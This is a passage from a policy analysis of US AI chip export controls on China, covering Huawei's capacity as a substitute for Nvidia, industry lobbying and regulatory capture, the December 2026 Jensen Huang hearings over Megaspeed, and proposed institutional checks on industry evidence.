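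An official could reply that commercial AI also adds to military potential, because the armed forces can adopt a private company's model. This is plausible, but then China's military needs have no clear upper limit, and almost no amount of foreign supply would be enough. The criterion could be very easy or nearly impossible to meet, depending on how broadly officials interpret "military".

Limiting American sales to civilian buyers would not solve the problem either. If Alibaba bought H200s in place of Huawei's chips, more of Huawei's limited output would be available to the military. Officials therefore need to compare the total computing power China could get with and without the American chips. For 2026, the sales Washington had approved would have roughly doubled Huawei's contribution, so on that measure Huawei's supply was not sufficient.

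### What Chinese developers would lose

If Huawei's chips were a good substitute, Chinese developers would not expect losing access to American chips to set them back much. On November 26, 2026, a week after new US limits on renting chips abroad took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that Moonshot, a Beijing company, expected serious delays. According to people familiar with the matter, Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models but might need a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

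Moonshot is more exposed than most Chinese developers. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company rents its computing power for training and prefers overseas providers. A company with its own data centers in China might lose less. The forecast also depends on a complete cutoff, but the US rule requires licenses and exempts smaller amounts of computing power.

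Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November target for its GLM-5.5 model. New computing restrictions could delay the release into 2027. But one source blamed the existing delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If the source is right, that part of the delay was not due to a lack of chips.

Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week. The company said a new design let the model match others three or four times its size. If that is right, better methods can make up for some of the missing computing power, though a developer with more chips could use the same methods.

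These reports rely on unnamed sources and mostly concern what might happen, so they do not prove that the controls work. But they are evidence against the claim that Chinese developers can easily turn to Huawei. Moonshot has a strong commercial reason to use any domestic chips that would keep it on schedule, yet it still expected a long delay. Its plans are weaker evidence of whether Huawei can replace the H200 in particular, because much of the computing power it rents may come from better chips.

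### Whether controls build up the rival

The industry's strongest argument is that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected market in which to expand its scale, technology and standards. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made this argument, which does not depend on Huawei being a good substitute today, in remarks prepared for a House committee interview on December 1, 2026. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* contrasted his position with that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants to sell to Chinese AI developers and Anthropic competes with them.

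The argument depends on several steps. Controls take Nvidia's products off the market, so Chinese companies buy from Huawei instead. Those sales pay for research and new factories, and customers help find faults in the chips and software. Huawei's products then improve faster than they would have in an open market.

Cambricon provides some of the best evidence for this. Its revenue from data center chips rose from 1.17 billion yuan in 2024 to 6.48 billion in 2025, and the average price of its main chip rose by 26%, according to Epoch AI. It also gained four large new customers. The United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025, which probably pushed buyers toward Cambricon. But demand for AI chips was rising everywhere, and Beijing was encouraging companies to buy domestic products, so the ban cannot account for all of the growth.

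Huawei's software, CANN, could improve in the same way. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI companies used it heavily and exposed its weaknesses. Chinese developers can do the same for CANN if they have to use Huawei's chips. This process had only begun by 2026, and many developers still chose Nvidia when they could.

#### The satellite precedent

Critics of export controls often cite commercial satellites. In 1998, after allegations that American satellite makers had helped China improve its rockets, Congress moved communications satellites to the US Munitions List. From March 1999 they came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons exports. A single controlled American part could bring an entire foreign satellite under these rules.

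European companies responded by designing satellites without American parts. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, and in 2007 a Chinese rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B. American companies lost market share after 1999 and blamed the controls. In 2014 the US government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list but kept the ban on exporting them to China.

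The case is good evidence that strict controls can lead foreign companies to replace American parts. It is weaker evidence that the controls created the competitors, because Europe already had capable satellite makers in the 1990s. Orders for communications satellites also slumped after 2000, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the rules and the market. The "ITAR-free" satellites also turned out to contain some controlled American parts. Thales Alenia Space blamed its suppliers for misclassifying the parts and stopped offering the product in 2013.

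Huawei is in a much worse position than the European satellite makers were. The satellite makers could buy advanced equipment and sell worldwide, while Huawei has trouble getting both the memory and the manufacturing capacity it needs. ASML and Tokyo Electron are more like the satellite makers, because they could also respond to US controls by replacing American parts.

#### China's plans before 2022

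In 2014, China set a goal of building a world-leading chip industry and created a national investment fund to pursue it. Cambricon was founded in 2016, and Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018. Huawei was selling AI chips made by TSMC before Washington cut off that supply in 2020.

These dates show that the effort began before the 2022 controls. But US restrictions on Huawei in 2019 and 2020 had already given it a reason to find Chinese suppliers. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024. Some of that increase was probably a response to US controls.

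Nvidia also conflates two kinds of control. Restrictions on selling AI chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment reduce the number Huawei can make. Huawei was already short of supply in 2026, so it could not quickly make more chips to meet additional orders. McGuire argues that Nvidia owes much of its lead over Huawei to the equipment controls.

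Over a longer period, steady demand makes it safer for Chinese companies to invest in factories, memory and software. The industry's argument is therefore stronger for the 2030s than for 2026. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much advanced AI matters in the next few years and how much the controls speed up Huawei's growth.

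#### Why selling chips might not stop Huawei

Beijing can reserve customers for Huawei even when Washington allows sales of American chips, as its handling of the H20 and H200 showed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, American rules required H200s ordered by Chinese customers to stay in China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly abroad.

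McGuire thought in 2025 that China was refusing H20s to negotiate for better chips. China later restricted the much better H200 too, which suggests that this was not its only reason, though Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwells.

Beijing can also admit American chips while Chinese companies are short of chips, then shut them out once Huawei can make more. Nvidia would then help Chinese developers through the shortage without taking many customers from Huawei in the long run. To show that its chip sales would hold Huawei back, Nvidia would need evidence that Beijing would keep the market open after that point. Its 2025 report, as The Wire China describes it, contained no such evidence.

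## How industry evidence reaches regulators and where it is distorted

Companies that want to sell abroad often have the best evidence about foreign availability. A chipmaker that loses an order can usually find out who won it and at what price. Its engineers take rivals' products apart, and its sales staff learn which features customers would give up for earlier delivery. Officials can study specifications and intelligence reports, but they do not bid for contracts or move a customer's software onto a foreign chip.

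Companies know much less about other questions. Nvidia has no special insight into how many chips the Chinese armed forces need, although the quantity criterion in Part 768 depends on that number. Companies also choose what to report, so they can mislead officials without telling them anything false. When SEMI told BIS about a good Chinese etching tool in 2014, it had no reason to add examples of bad ones.

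In 1998, computer exporters told GAO that they knew of no tier 3 sale lost to a foreign rival. This admission deserved more weight than the industry's warnings about foreign competition because statements that hurt the speaker's own case are easier to trust.

### Technical Advisory Committees

Commerce's Technical Advisory Committees bring together industry engineers and government officials. GAO explained in December 2000 that Commerce picks the industry members from firms whose products it controls or may soon control, and tries to balance large and small firms. The members advise on the technical limits in the rules and on how Commerce administers the rules. Under BIS's regulations, industry members are unpaid, need a security clearance and can serve at most four years in a row.

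The committees' strongest power is to certify that an item has foreign availability, which starts the 90-day deadline in Part 768. They cannot change a control themselves. They usually hold part of a meeting in public and close the rest to discuss classified or proprietary information. In the closed part, engineers with clearances can hear the government's evidence and point out mistakes in it, but outsiders cannot tell whether a member gave neutral technical advice or argued for an employer.

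The committee on information systems gave sound advice in May 1999 when it reported that people had built clusters from readily available parts with a combined rating of about 70,000 MTOPS, far above the thresholds of the time. The finding helped the computer makers' case for looser controls, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and did not sell computers, confirmed it the following February. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, added that clusters were harder to operate than to build.

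According to GAO, President Clinton's two reports to Congress in 2000 still justified higher thresholds by discussing individual computers and did not address clusters. In this case the industry's evidence was accurate and an independent laboratory had checked it, but the White House left it out of the reports.

### Public comments and commissioned studies

When BIS asks for public comments, anyone can read a company's argument and reply to it, and a rival can correct a false claim about its own products. But companies can submit confidential figures separately, so the public version may lack the sales data needed to verify a claim.

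Congress exempted most export rules from the usual requirement to seek public comment first. BIS therefore often asks for comments after a rule is in force, as it did with the remote access rule in November 2026. By then officials have defended the rule and companies have begun to adapt to it, so even good evidence may change little.

Studies can examine a market at greater length, but it matters who pays for them and who supplies the data. The 1995 Stanford study relied partly on manufacturers' confidential figures, and a computer industry lobby helped pay for the 1999 encryption survey. Both were published, so critics could examine their methods. But Nvidia gave its report on Huawei to the administration privately, so outside analysts could not warn officials at the time that it seemed to have counted dies as finished chips.

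### Lobbying and private access

Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying has grown quickly from a low level. It reached $4.9 million in 2025, seven times the 2024 figure, but Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The advocacy group Issue One put Nvidia's spending at $1.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, and it reported $1.25 million for the second. Nvidia has also moved to form a political action committee, which can give money to candidates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*.

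Companies have to disclose which bills and rules they lobby on, but not which side they take. Nvidia's filing for the last quarter of 2025, quoted by the data company Quiver Quantitative, lists the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported chips, and changes to the export regulations.

Companies also lobby through trade associations, which makes their total effort hard to measure. CBS News reported in *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run a campaign costing nearly $10.5 million, partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not trace $3.7 million of that total. The safer figure is the $4.97 million that Nvidia reported for its own team in 2025.

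Spending is probably a poor measure of Nvidia's influence. Axios (2025) observed in July that Nvidia was winning major decisions in Washington while spending less than other technology giants. Its access to officials may explain more. Sources told CBS News that Teter spoke with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. An engineer at a small research group would have had trouble reaching them even once, even with a better estimate of Huawei's output.

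Jensen Huang also had direct access to the President. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that he discussed export controls with Trump on December 3, 2025, while officials were considering H200 sales. Trump approved the sales five days later. The timing does not prove that the meeting changed Trump's mind, since he had also been negotiating with China, but nobody outside the meeting can check what Huang told him about Huawei.

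Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang met privately with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. John Kennedy, a Republican on the committee, did not attend and said he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on chip sales, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*. Huang declined to testify at a public hearing in June 2026 and afterward had a private dinner with Republican senators. Elizabeth Warren criticized this in a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee.

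Private contacts may also leave few records. Huang later told House members that he routinely deleted his messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any with Trump, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

### What BIS can check for itself

BIS has limited means to check what companies tell it. Congress gave the agency $191 million for fiscal 2025 and $235 million for fiscal 2026. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in one quarter of 2026 were about ten times BIS's budget for that year. In the mid-2020s, BIS had roughly 500 to 600 employees to handle licensing, enforcement and rules for every kind of dual-use product. In 2025 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia, the region where officials most suspected chip smuggling.

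Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the Commerce Department had lost technical expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026). An official who cannot judge whether a chip's memory bandwidth makes up for its slower arithmetic has to ask someone who can, and many of those people work for chip companies.

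### When influence becomes capture

A regulator is captured when its decisions come to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public purpose it was given. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), add that this must happen repeatedly and that the industry must cause it deliberately. To prove capture, a critic has to define the public interest independently, show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry caused the move.

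This test is demanding, as it should be, because a regulator that agrees with a company may simply have heard a good argument, as when Commerce decontrolled desktop computers in 1989. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which regulation still does some good but less than it should. The AI chip controls could at most be weak capture, because they still keep Nvidia's best chips from Chinese buyers.

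The H200 decision meets parts of the test because policy moved in Nvidia's favor and Nvidia had worked for that result. But people still disagree about whether the sales served the public interest, and the trade talks with China could also explain the decision. At other times, the government acted against Nvidia's commercial interest, banning H20 sales in April 2025 and restricting remote access in November 2026.

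Companies can distort a regulator's decisions even when their influence falls well short of capture, for example when the regulator depends on them for information. Officials who rely on manufacturers for production data and forecasts tend to see the market as the manufacturers do, even if nobody intends to deceive them. The Stanford team ran this risk in 1995, although its authors were independent. Dependence also makes officials reluctant to anger a company whose help they will need for the next rule.

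A regulator can also have too much information. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, called this "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). In ordinary US rulemaking, an agency that ignores a serious comment risks losing in court, so companies have good reason to send long, highly technical comments. Agency staff spend their time answering them, while groups with less money fall behind and drop out. The agency ends up hearing mainly from one side, even though no one has hidden anything.

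Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters tested part of this in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), a study of about 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Before proposing a rule, the Environmental Protection Agency had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with industry as with public interest groups.

Export controls fit Wagner's theory only partly. Courts can rarely review BIS's rules, so BIS can disregard a long comment at little legal risk. Industry still sends BIS large amounts of information through license applications, product specifications and repeated calls to officials. Because much of this exchange is confidential, outside groups often do not know that there is an argument to answer.

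### The government's share of chip sales

A government that earns money from a sale has its own reason to approve it. In August 2025 President Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20% of its revenue from H20 sales to China and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down to 15%. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

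The arrangement was legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for processing license applications. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to treat a harbor charge as a fee for services because it rose with the value of exported cargo. The same defense would be weak for the chip payment, which was a percentage of revenue.

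The government collects its 25% on the H200 as an import tariff when chips bound for China pass through the United States. The tariff rests on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. Because Congress has authorized it, the tariff is safer in court than a share of export revenue. When Trump announced the plan, Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) called the charge an "export tax", which fairly describes its effect, since chips for American data centers are exempt. Nvidia would have the clearest right to sue, but it has little reason to challenge a payment that came with permission to sell.

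A 25% charge on the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter ending October 25 would raise about $600 million, or two and a half times BIS's annual budget. If companies shipped all 879,000 approved chips at an assumed $25,000 each, the charge would raise about $5.5 billion, roughly 0.1% of federal revenue.

The revenue from approved sales goes to the Treasury, so licensing officers gain nothing from approving them. The President and the Commerce Secretary have a stronger incentive to approve sales because they can present the revenue as a success. They can calculate exactly how much the Treasury would lose if a sale were refused, but nobody can quantify the harm to security if it were approved.

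Officials announced the chip payments together with the permission to sell, which makes it harder to believe that they judged the risk separately. The arrangement also gives the Dutch government a good reply when Washington asks it to give up ASML's sales for the sake of security. One could reasonably object that the government already gains from exports through its 21% tax on corporate profits, and that a 25% tariff makes the chips less attractive to buy. But corporate tax applies whatever the government decides about a particular license.

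By Carpenter and Moss's definition this is not capture, because the President asked for the money. It could still lead to the same decisions.

### Interests on the side of control

Security agencies are also biased, toward blocking sales. Congress will blame the officials who approved a sale if the chip turns up in a Chinese weapons laboratory, but when officials block a harmless sale, the company loses revenue and few people notice. The Defense Department's one-sided objections to Commerce's drafts in the 1980s fit this pattern.

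The rules for the Entity List, BIS's trade blacklist, also favor restriction. A committee of several departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. It can also act on a risk without proof of a violation.

Some of the evidence for export controls is classified, so companies cannot see or rebut it. Secrecy may be necessary, for example to protect a source inside a Chinese chipmaker. But a secret estimate of Huawei's output can contain the same mistakes as a public one, and fewer engineers can look for them. In the 1990s, the NSA warned about weak foreign encryption products without naming any, so its warnings were just as hard to check.

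Some companies want controls. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it holds back their competitors. Anthropic supports tight chip controls on security grounds, but the controls also slow its Chinese competitors, and chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China may be available to American buyers.

Anthropic has spent more than Nvidia on lobbying on this and other issues. Issue One reported that Anthropic spent nearly $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.97 million in the second. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company's lobbyists met members of both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, and that export controls were among the main subjects.

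AI developers (including OpenAI and Anthropic) and individual executives and investors also gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). These donors do not all want the same rules.

Neither Anthropic's commercial interest nor Nvidia's makes its argument wrong. Anthropic knows from experience how much computing power it takes to train and run a leading model, so it is a good source on what a Chinese developer could do with another 100,000 chips. But it does not sell chips, and its view of Huawei's production is second-hand. Nvidia competes with Huawei for customers and should know more about Huawei's products, but it also has a stronger reason to exaggerate them.

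### The hearings of December 2026

In December 2026, two House committees and the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Officials had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China.

The House committees questioned him under oath for nearly 12 hours on December 1. He answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to a count by the committees that NPR reported. Lying under oath is a crime, but investigators have little to check when a witness says he does not remember.

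The committee chairmen accused Huang of "willful blindness" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) and urged Congress to pass export control legislation by the end of the year. They also chose the excerpts that accompanied their statement. The full 253-page transcript is a better source than either side's summary.

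Senators then pressed Huang on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he did not give a number. Chris McGuire, who considered this the most important thing to learn, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that Huang "could not, or would not" provide it. Either is possible, because Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build them into servers and sell the servers. Investigators would learn more from the shipping records of Nvidia and its customers than from asking Huang.

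Huang admitted to senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In May he had said that China had "all the chips they need" and so did not need Nvidia's (quoted in Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*). If Chinese buyers had all the chips they needed, few would pay smugglers for more. Huang could reply that people smuggle only the most advanced models, or that he was speaking of China's security needs, which he also called well supplied. Either reply would make his claim much narrower than the one in the headline.

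The hearings produced many accusations and few findings. This is where the main ones stood in early December:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Smugglers are moving Nvidia chips into China | Huang said under oath that he believes so |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Under criminal investigation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Megaspeed poses a significant risk of diversion | An official judgment, and the basis for putting it on the Entity List |
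| Nvidia sold restricted chips to customers it believed would divert them | Huang denies it, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia |
| Nvidia's $25 million donation for a White House ballroom influenced the H200 decision a month later | A House Democrat raised the possibility, and Huang said the two were unrelated |

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on November 23. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the listing rule does not state that any diversion occurred. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments had announced a week earlier that Justice was leading a criminal investigation.

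The case also shows how much the controls rely on companies to check their own customers. McGuire cites New York Times reporting that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singapore company took ownership of it. Three weeks before the ownership change, Commerce had extended its chip controls to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. These facts do not prove that Nvidia knew of any diversion, but a careful seller would have asked more questions before Megaspeed began buying billions of dollars' worth of chips.

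Nvidia earns money when a server maker buys its chips, wherever the servers end up, so it had a reason not to look too closely at who finally used them. Huang told senators that those companies are "not my customers", and he is right that a chip designer cannot easily monitor them. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that no company alone could stop smuggling. He also described a new chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and Fleet Intelligence, a technology for detecting smuggled chips. At the hearing, he conceded that some customers and countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence.

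Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. Huang testified that he learned of this only afterward and did not know the reason, and that Nvidia's site visits had found no evidence of smuggling. According to McGuire, Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, which the internal list could not prevent because it stopped only Nvidia's direct sales. The Entity List binds every seller, and BIS, which had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, could have added the company to it earlier. BIS waited until 17 months after Nvidia had reportedly stopped selling to Megaspeed.

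## Institutional designs for weighing industry evidence

BIS cannot judge a claim about Huawei's chips without information from companies whose profits depend on its conclusion. Researchers, legislators and former officials have proposed ways to use that information without letting the companies set export limits. Two of these proposals, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, were close to passing Congress in December 2026.

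### A public test based on total computing power

Part 768 has written criteria, makes the claimant supply evidence and sets deadlines. BIS could extend it to the AI chip controls by amending the regulation. It could also drop the question about military needs, which have no clear upper limit for AI, and ask how much of its computing power a country would still get if the United States refused the proposed sales:

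share = F ÷ (F + E)

Here F is the computing power of the chips the country can get from non-US suppliers in a year, and E is the computing power of the proposed American exports.

Suppose BIS required a share of at least 90%. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 880,000 H100s, and the exports that Washington approved equal about 879,000, so Huawei's share of the combined total is 50%. If BIS leaves out the 44% of Huawei's output that depends on stockpiled or smuggled memory, the share falls to 36%. Including other Chinese chipmakers would raise these figures, but probably not close to 90%. If BIS counted all of Huawei's output, exports equal to up to about 98,000 H100s would pass. BIS would have to add up all the applications in a year, or a company could pass by splitting one large sale into many small ones.

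Evidence cannot establish that 90% is the right number, because officials have to decide how much extra computing power they will tolerate. Publishing a figure would let outsiders see and criticize that decision.

A company that wants a looser rule should have to prove its case, because BIS can reverse a wrongful refusal more easily than it can recover chips already shipped. The company would still lose revenue, and perhaps a customer, while it waited for the reversal.

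Deadlines are harder to design. Bills in the 1980s would have ended the license requirement whenever Commerce missed a deadline, which would have rewarded companies for sending more material than the staff could read. A rule could instead require BIS to publish its draft finding and evidence on the day it misses a deadline, and keep the control in place until BIS decides.

The procedure would be cheap. Commerce's foreign availability office cost about $1.2 million in 1987, or roughly $3.5 million in 2026 prices, which is 1.5% of BIS's budget. Companies could still sway the result by influencing how BIS defines a comparable chip, since Huawei's products compare well with the H20 but badly with the B200. Officials could also avoid the test by choosing a different legal basis for a control, as BIS did when it based the chip rules on regional stability. Congress could close that gap by writing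 the test into the Export Control Reform Act.

### Separating fact-finding from the decision

American trade law already divides some cases between two agencies. When a company complains that foreign rivals are dumping goods in the United States, the Commerce Department decides whether the prices are unfairly low, and the US International Trade Commission decides whether the imports are injuring an American industry. No more than three of the commission's six members can belong to the same party, and the commission can compel companies to answer its questions.

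A similar body could estimate Huawei's production and test its chips, then leave the decision to BIS or the President. In December 2025, by contrast, the White House reportedly compared Huawei's systems with Nvidia's while deciding whether to let Nvidia sell. Officials who want a trade deal may readily accept a generous estimate of Huawei's output.

The Energy Department's laboratories are good candidates for the testing. They run some of the world's largest computers, and in 2000 Lawrence Livermore confirmed the industry's report on clusters. They would need legal clearance to test Huawei's Ascend chips, because BIS has warned that using them could violate US controls. The laboratories also buy large systems built with Nvidia and AMD chips, so they are not entirely independent of the industry.

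Separating fact-finding from decision-making does not guarantee that anyone will use the findings. Laboratory scientists had evidence about nuclear weapons design before the 1996 decision on computer exports, but according to Commerce, that evidence played no part in it. Congress could require officials to state in writing whether they accept the fact-finders' conclusions and, if not, why.

The choice of members matters at least as much as the separation. The encryption board proposed in 1999 would have had a private-sector majority, so the industry would have controlled the findings. A board of intelligence officials would probably lean the other way. The new body would also add months to each case, and a President who could dismiss its members could still pressure them.

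### Independent audits

GAO's 1988 and 1998 audits found long delays and unsupported conclusions that Commerce had not disclosed. But the 1998 reports appeared more than two and a half years after the looser computer rules took effect. An auditor working before a decision could check a company's claims against its order books, laboratory tests and correspondence with customers.

Auditors are less reliable when they depend on the company they audit for work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other inspectors recheck some of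 their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

BIS could use the same arrangement for the independent laboratories that test H200s before export. It could assign the laboratories itself, pay them from a fund that all exporters contribute to, and retest some of the chips. The experiment made several changes at once, so it does not show which one mattered most.

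Auditors should publish their reports, giving sensitive figures as ranges. In the 2015 etching case, BIS published no production figures, but it could have said, for example, that Chinese companies made between 50 and 100 tools a year, without revealing any company's exact sales.

### How the FDA handles company data

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends on industry evidence as heavily as BIS does, because drug companies usually run and pay for the trials of their own products. Since 1962 the law has required a company to show through well-controlled studies that its drug works. Companies must send the FDA their plans before they test a new drug on people, and must register most later trials in a public database. FDA reviewers then reanalyze data on individual patients, and inspectors visit some trial sites.

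*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) shows why the full record matters. It compares the FDA's records of 74 registered trials with what medical journals published about them. The FDA judged about half of the trials positive, but 94% of the published ones seemed positive. Most of the trials without positive results went unpublished, and journals presented others as successes.

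BIS could require companies to register studies in advance. A chip company planning to compare its products with Huawei's would tell BIS before it knew the result, and would have to submit the result whatever it was. BIS could also require a claimant to hand over every internal assessment of the foreign rival from the previous two years. If Nvidia's engineers had told their managers that Huawei was struggling, officials would see that alongside the report saying Huawei could satisfy global demand.

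The comparison has limits. A drug company can give the FDA its own product to examine, but a foreign availability claim concerns another company's product, and Huawei has no duty to open its factories to American inspectors. The FDA also has far more scientific staff.

Fees from drug companies pay for much of the FDA's drug review, including those staff. When the fees began in 1992, the FDA agreed to review deadlines in return. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA economists disputed the data. If the finding is right, it is another reason not to let a missed deadline end an export control.

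### Better government data on foreign supply

BIS could check companies' claims much more easily if it had its own estimate of Huawei's output. The Defense Production Act already lets BIS require American companies to answer surveys about their industries. It could ask Nvidia and AMD to report each order they lose to a Chinese chip, and ask toolmakers what equipment they have sold to each Chinese factory.

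Analysts could then estimate how many chips Huawei could make with its working dies and how many it could make with its memory. The smaller number is the limit on output. By Patel and colleagues' figures, an official who looked only at dies in 2025 would have overestimated Huawei's 2026 output about fivefold.

Intelligence agencies may be able to learn things that surveys don't reveal, such as how many of SMIC's dies work. Outside researchers can publish their methods for others to criticize, but their estimates are often less independent than they look. Nvidia's 2025 report drew on CSIS and SemiAnalysis, so its agreement with them did not independently confirm their findings. Research firms may also sell their work to chip companies and investors.

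The government should therefore track how accurate each estimator's forecasts are. If each estimator gave a range for Huawei's output next year, BIS could later compare it with the best evidence of what Huawei made and give more weight to estimators with good records. The US officials who forecast Huawei's 2026 output in December 2025 would probably have a poor record.

The AI Overwatch Act would require some of this work. Under the House text of June 2026 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), the Commerce Secretary would have to send Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" that covers China's AI chip production for fiscal 2026 and 2027 and compares it with production in the United States and allied countries. The Secretary would also have to determine in the strategy whether China would slow its own chip program if it could buy American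 chips. Jensen Huang and David Sacks based much of their case for sales on the prediction that it would.

Another required analysis would examine what AI capabilities China would have if it relied only on chips made with Chinese equipment. This would help in judging the equipment controls, but it would understate Huawei's present supply, because SMIC still uses many foreign machines. Advocates of tighter controls could quote the lower figure out of context.

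The Commerce Secretary would also lead the strategy, in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence. A Secretary who had promoted chip sales would therefore oversee the estimates used to judge those sales. The bill allows the Director to submit a separate assessment for individual licenses, and the same right would be valuable for the production estimates.

### Reviewing thresholds on a schedule

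Annual reviews, which Goodman and colleagues recommended for computers in 1995, would keep officials from waiting until companies lobbied them. But officials also need a rule for choosing the new threshold. In 1999 they in effect followed Intel's product plans, which contained no information about foreign supply.

A better rule would tie the threshold to measured foreign output. It would rank a country's own chips from most to least powerful and add up the computing power they supply in that order. BIS would set the threshold at the TPP of the chip that brings the running total to, for example, 8 billion units. That figure is invented, and it stands for the amount officials have decided is enough to make the control ineffective below that threshold.

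| Chip (invented) | TPP | Measured annual output | Total computing power | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | 200,000 | 2.4 billion | 2.4 billion |
| B | 8,000 | 500,000 | 4.0 billion | 6.4 billion |
| C | 4,000 | 900,000 | 3.6 billion | 10.0 billion |

Chips A and B together supply 6.4 billion units, which is not enough. Adding chip C takes the total past 8 billion, so BIS sets the threshold at 4,000.

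Suppose an American chip company submits its own estimate. Chip A contains two dies, and the company mistakenly counts each die as a chip, so it reports 400,000 chips instead of 200,000. The computing power credited to chip A doubles to 4.8 billion, and the total for chips A and B rises to 8.8 billion. If BIS accepts the estimate, it sets the threshold at 8,000, twice as high as it should be.

American companies could then sell chips rated just below 8,000 without a license. A million of them would supply nearly 8 billion units of computing power, more than three times the 2.4 billion-unit error in counting one foreign product.

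BIS could limit the damage from a bad estimate by using the lower of two independent estimates, which would keep the threshold at 4,000 here. It could also cap each year's increase at 25%, which would limit the threshold to 5,000 until the next review. Both safeguards would also delay justified increases.

A security agency could make the opposite error. If it excluded chip B because the chip used stockpiled memory, the other two would total only 6 billion, and BIS would have no basis for a threshold of even 4,000. Whether the exclusion was right would depend on how long the stockpile would last.

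The rule has two weaknesses even with perfect data. It moves in jumps, so companies would fight hardest over estimates close to the 8 billion mark. It also doesn't limit the number of chips below the threshold, so BIS would need to combine it with a cap on total sales. Foreign companies could also distort the data by exaggerating their production to get a looser American rule, or by hiding it to keep American competitors out.

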